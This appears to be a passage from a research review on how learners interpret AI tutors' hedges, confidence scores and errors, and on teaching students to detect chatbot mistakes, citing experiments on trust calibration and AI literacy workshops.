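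First-person hedges had a clearer benefit in an experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional search engine based on a language model. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but…", people agreed with the system less often and answered more questions correctly. An exploratory analysis suggested that they were less likely to accept wrong answers, though they still accepted some. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, a phrase that mentioned uncertainty without saying "I" was less effective.

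Without a warning, people who read a model's default explanations tend to overestimate how often it is right, according to a study by Steyvers and colleagues (2025) cited in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026). A confidence score can correct people's general level of trust, but in an experiment described in the 2026 paper, scores did not improve decisions. Participants couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

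People respond at least slightly to differences in an AI system's certainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the system's certainty was high and about 5.6 when it was low. Adding an explanation did not change their confidence.

None of these experiments measured learning. Participants made decisions while they could see the model's answer, and nobody tested later what they had understood or remembered. A project at Saarland University, *Fallible AI tutoring*, may provide better evidence. Its researchers are designing a tutor whose accuracy and expressed confidence they can vary separately, to see how each affects the way learners monitor the answers and their own learning.

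### Learning what a confidence score means

Students might learn from experience how far to trust a model's confidence scores. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested this with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots for a second, then saw an AI system's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgement was correct. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so people could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

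| Confidence scores | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, with high scores for wrong answers | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for scores that were consistently too high or too low. Reversed scores were much harder to correct for, and 44% of the people who saw them failed to learn the pattern.

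Li and Steyvers modelled how a person turns a stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that the AI is right:

ln(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × ln(c / (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w 0.69. With these values, people would interpret a stated confidence of 50% as a 65% chance that the AI is right, and 20% as about 41%. A student who reacted the same way would take a low score less seriously than they should. Each round of feedback changes b and w in proportion to how surprising the result was.

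A student using a chatbot rarely gets this feedback. Someone who accepts the 3% misconception may not find out for weeks, if ever, that it is wrong, and by then may have forgotten the model's stated confidence. The scores in the experiment were also far more informative than any detector's. Their averages for right and wrong answers were four standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.998, compared with the 0.79 that Farquhar and colleagues reported for semantic entropy. Half of the AI's answers were also wrong, so participants saw many more errors than a student with a good tutor would.

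### What "likely" means

Words such as "probably" and "likely" sound more natural than percentages, but a student may interpret them differently from how the model uses them. Mayank Kejriwal of the University of Southern California and colleagues published a study of this problem in *npj Complexity*. According to the headline of USC Viterbi's *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (2026), chatbots use "likely" for a probability of 80%, while people understand it as 65%. Kejriwal wrote in AIhub's *Probably doesn't mean the same thing to your AI* (2026) that even advanced reasoning did not always close the gap between the data and the words.

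Suppose an AI tutor calls 100 of its explanations "likely" right, and 80 of them are. A student who takes "likely" to mean that only 65 are right will be more suspicious than necessary. If the tutor is overconfident and only 65 are right, the student's misunderstanding cancels out the tutor's error. Developers therefore have to check both how students interpret a word like "likely" and how often the explanations it describes are right.

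People don't agree with one another about what these words mean either. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which "possible" stood for anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of about 42%. People also take the same word to mean a higher chance when the event is common or its consequences are serious.

People also hedge to be polite. Someone may say "you might have misunderstood this paragraph" even when certain that the other person has. A student could therefore mistake a model's real doubt for politeness, especially because tutors often soften their corrections.

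Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity, and listeners tended to prefer them in earlier studies. But Ulmer and colleagues warn that a number from a machine can seem more precise than it is, and that people with weak numerical skills may misinterpret it. Some students in a first statistics course will have this difficulty. A student who reads "97% confidence" beside an explanation of p = 0.03 may even think the two figures are connected.

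### Showing answers that disagree

A tutor could show the student several sampled answers instead of converting the disagreement between them into a score. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes a second study by Kim and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from a model. Visible inconsistencies and sources each reduced reliance on wrong answers.

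Inconsistency can also make students distrust a model for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In *User Perception of Response Inconsistency and Trust in AI-Assisted Learning*, Srinivasaprasad, Kanbur and Duffy gave 31 graduate students verbal reasoning questions and help from a simulated chatbot. They varied the style of its replies between questions, making some long, some unstructured and some ambiguous. Students who noticed more inconsistency reported more damage to their trust (a correlation of 0.62) and to their learning (0.50).

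Srinivasaprasad and colleagues report that neither feeling was related to how many questions the students got right. With only 31 students, the study could have missed a modest relationship. But it suggests that a tutor could lose students' trust by changing its format, even without making any errors.

Contradictions about facts may leave a student unsure what to do next. One of Bo's students complained that the database tutor "told me one thing then corrected itself", leaving them unsure what to believe. The display would also not expose an error that the model repeats.

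### Distrust and reliance

A warning may lower a student's trust in a model without changing how much they use it. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) studied eight students who compared explanations from people and from an AI system. They trusted the human experts more but relied on them less, because they were anxious about asking for help or feared being judged. They relied heavily on the AI, mainly because it was easy to reach and anonymous. The sample is too small to show how common this is, but a flag that advises students to ask a teacher could fail because they are reluctant to ask.

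Learners can also make mistakes by distrusting correct answers. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) analysed 315 attempts at quiz problems by students who could use ChatGPT. Students got the problem wrong after ignoring a correct suggestion in 46 attempts (14.6%) and after following an incorrect one in 13 (4.1%). The paper takes this difference as evidence that students thought critically and did not rely on AI too much. But the counts also depend on how many correct and incorrect suggestions ChatGPT made, and a student who ignores a correct suggestion and then answers wrongly has not judged it well. Warnings that flag correct answers could make such mistakes more common.

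### Teaching students to find errors

If students can't rely on warnings, schools can try to teach them to judge answers themselves. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Students also practised judging whether a prompt was complete and whether the reply met their goal.

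Two days after the workshop, 116 students, 76 of whom had attended, solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information, so they tended to produce vague or incomplete answers. Attendees accepted 51.5% of these poor prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other students. After accepting one, attendees asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Attendees also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

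The school assigned whole classes to the two groups by timetable, so the groups may have differed before the workshop. The errors were also easier to notice than a false definition, because students could compare the chatbot's reply with the exercise on their desk. Clerc and colleagues did not teach students to check facts against other sources. They tested students only two days after the workshop and with the chatbot available, so the study can't show whether the new habits lasted or helped students learn science.

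Some university teachers have made finding errors part of a graded assignment. Dang and Nguyen, in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations* (2025), describe an econometrics course at a British business school in which 211 students had to identify errors in answers from ChatGPT-3.5. The paper reports in one place that 20% of students failed to detect the errors, but in others that only 20% succeeded.

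Two months after the coursework, the researchers surveyed the students and randomly chose one group to receive a version that began by stating that few of their classmates had found the errors. Only 43 students replied. Because everyone had the same coursework, this randomized experiment did not test whether the assignment taught students to find errors.

According to the paper's text, students who read this statement were less confident about detecting errors and more worried about them. The table shows the opposite, with their average confidence at 3.35 out of 4, compared with 1.69 for the other group, and their average worry at 2.25, compared with 3.69. The table's columns may have the wrong labels, but it isn't clear from the paper which version is right. The text and table are consistent only in showing that both groups wanted more training on AI's errors.

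Schools have started this kind of teaching without waiting for better evidence. In August 2026, The Star's *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* reported that for many schools, AI literacy means helping children see chatbots' flaws. Educators in Charleston, South Carolina, met before the new school year to discuss bringing AI into the classroom.

A tutor can also give students regular practice at finding mistakes. *Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. In one mode, the student writes code and the tutor asks guiding questions. In the other, the student gives instructions in ordinary language and the tutor deliberately writes code with subtle mistakes or missing logic for the student to find. Running the code may reveal a mistake the student missed, but a statistics tutor that planted the 3% misconception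 in an explanation would have to reveal the error afterwards, or students who missed it might go on believing it.
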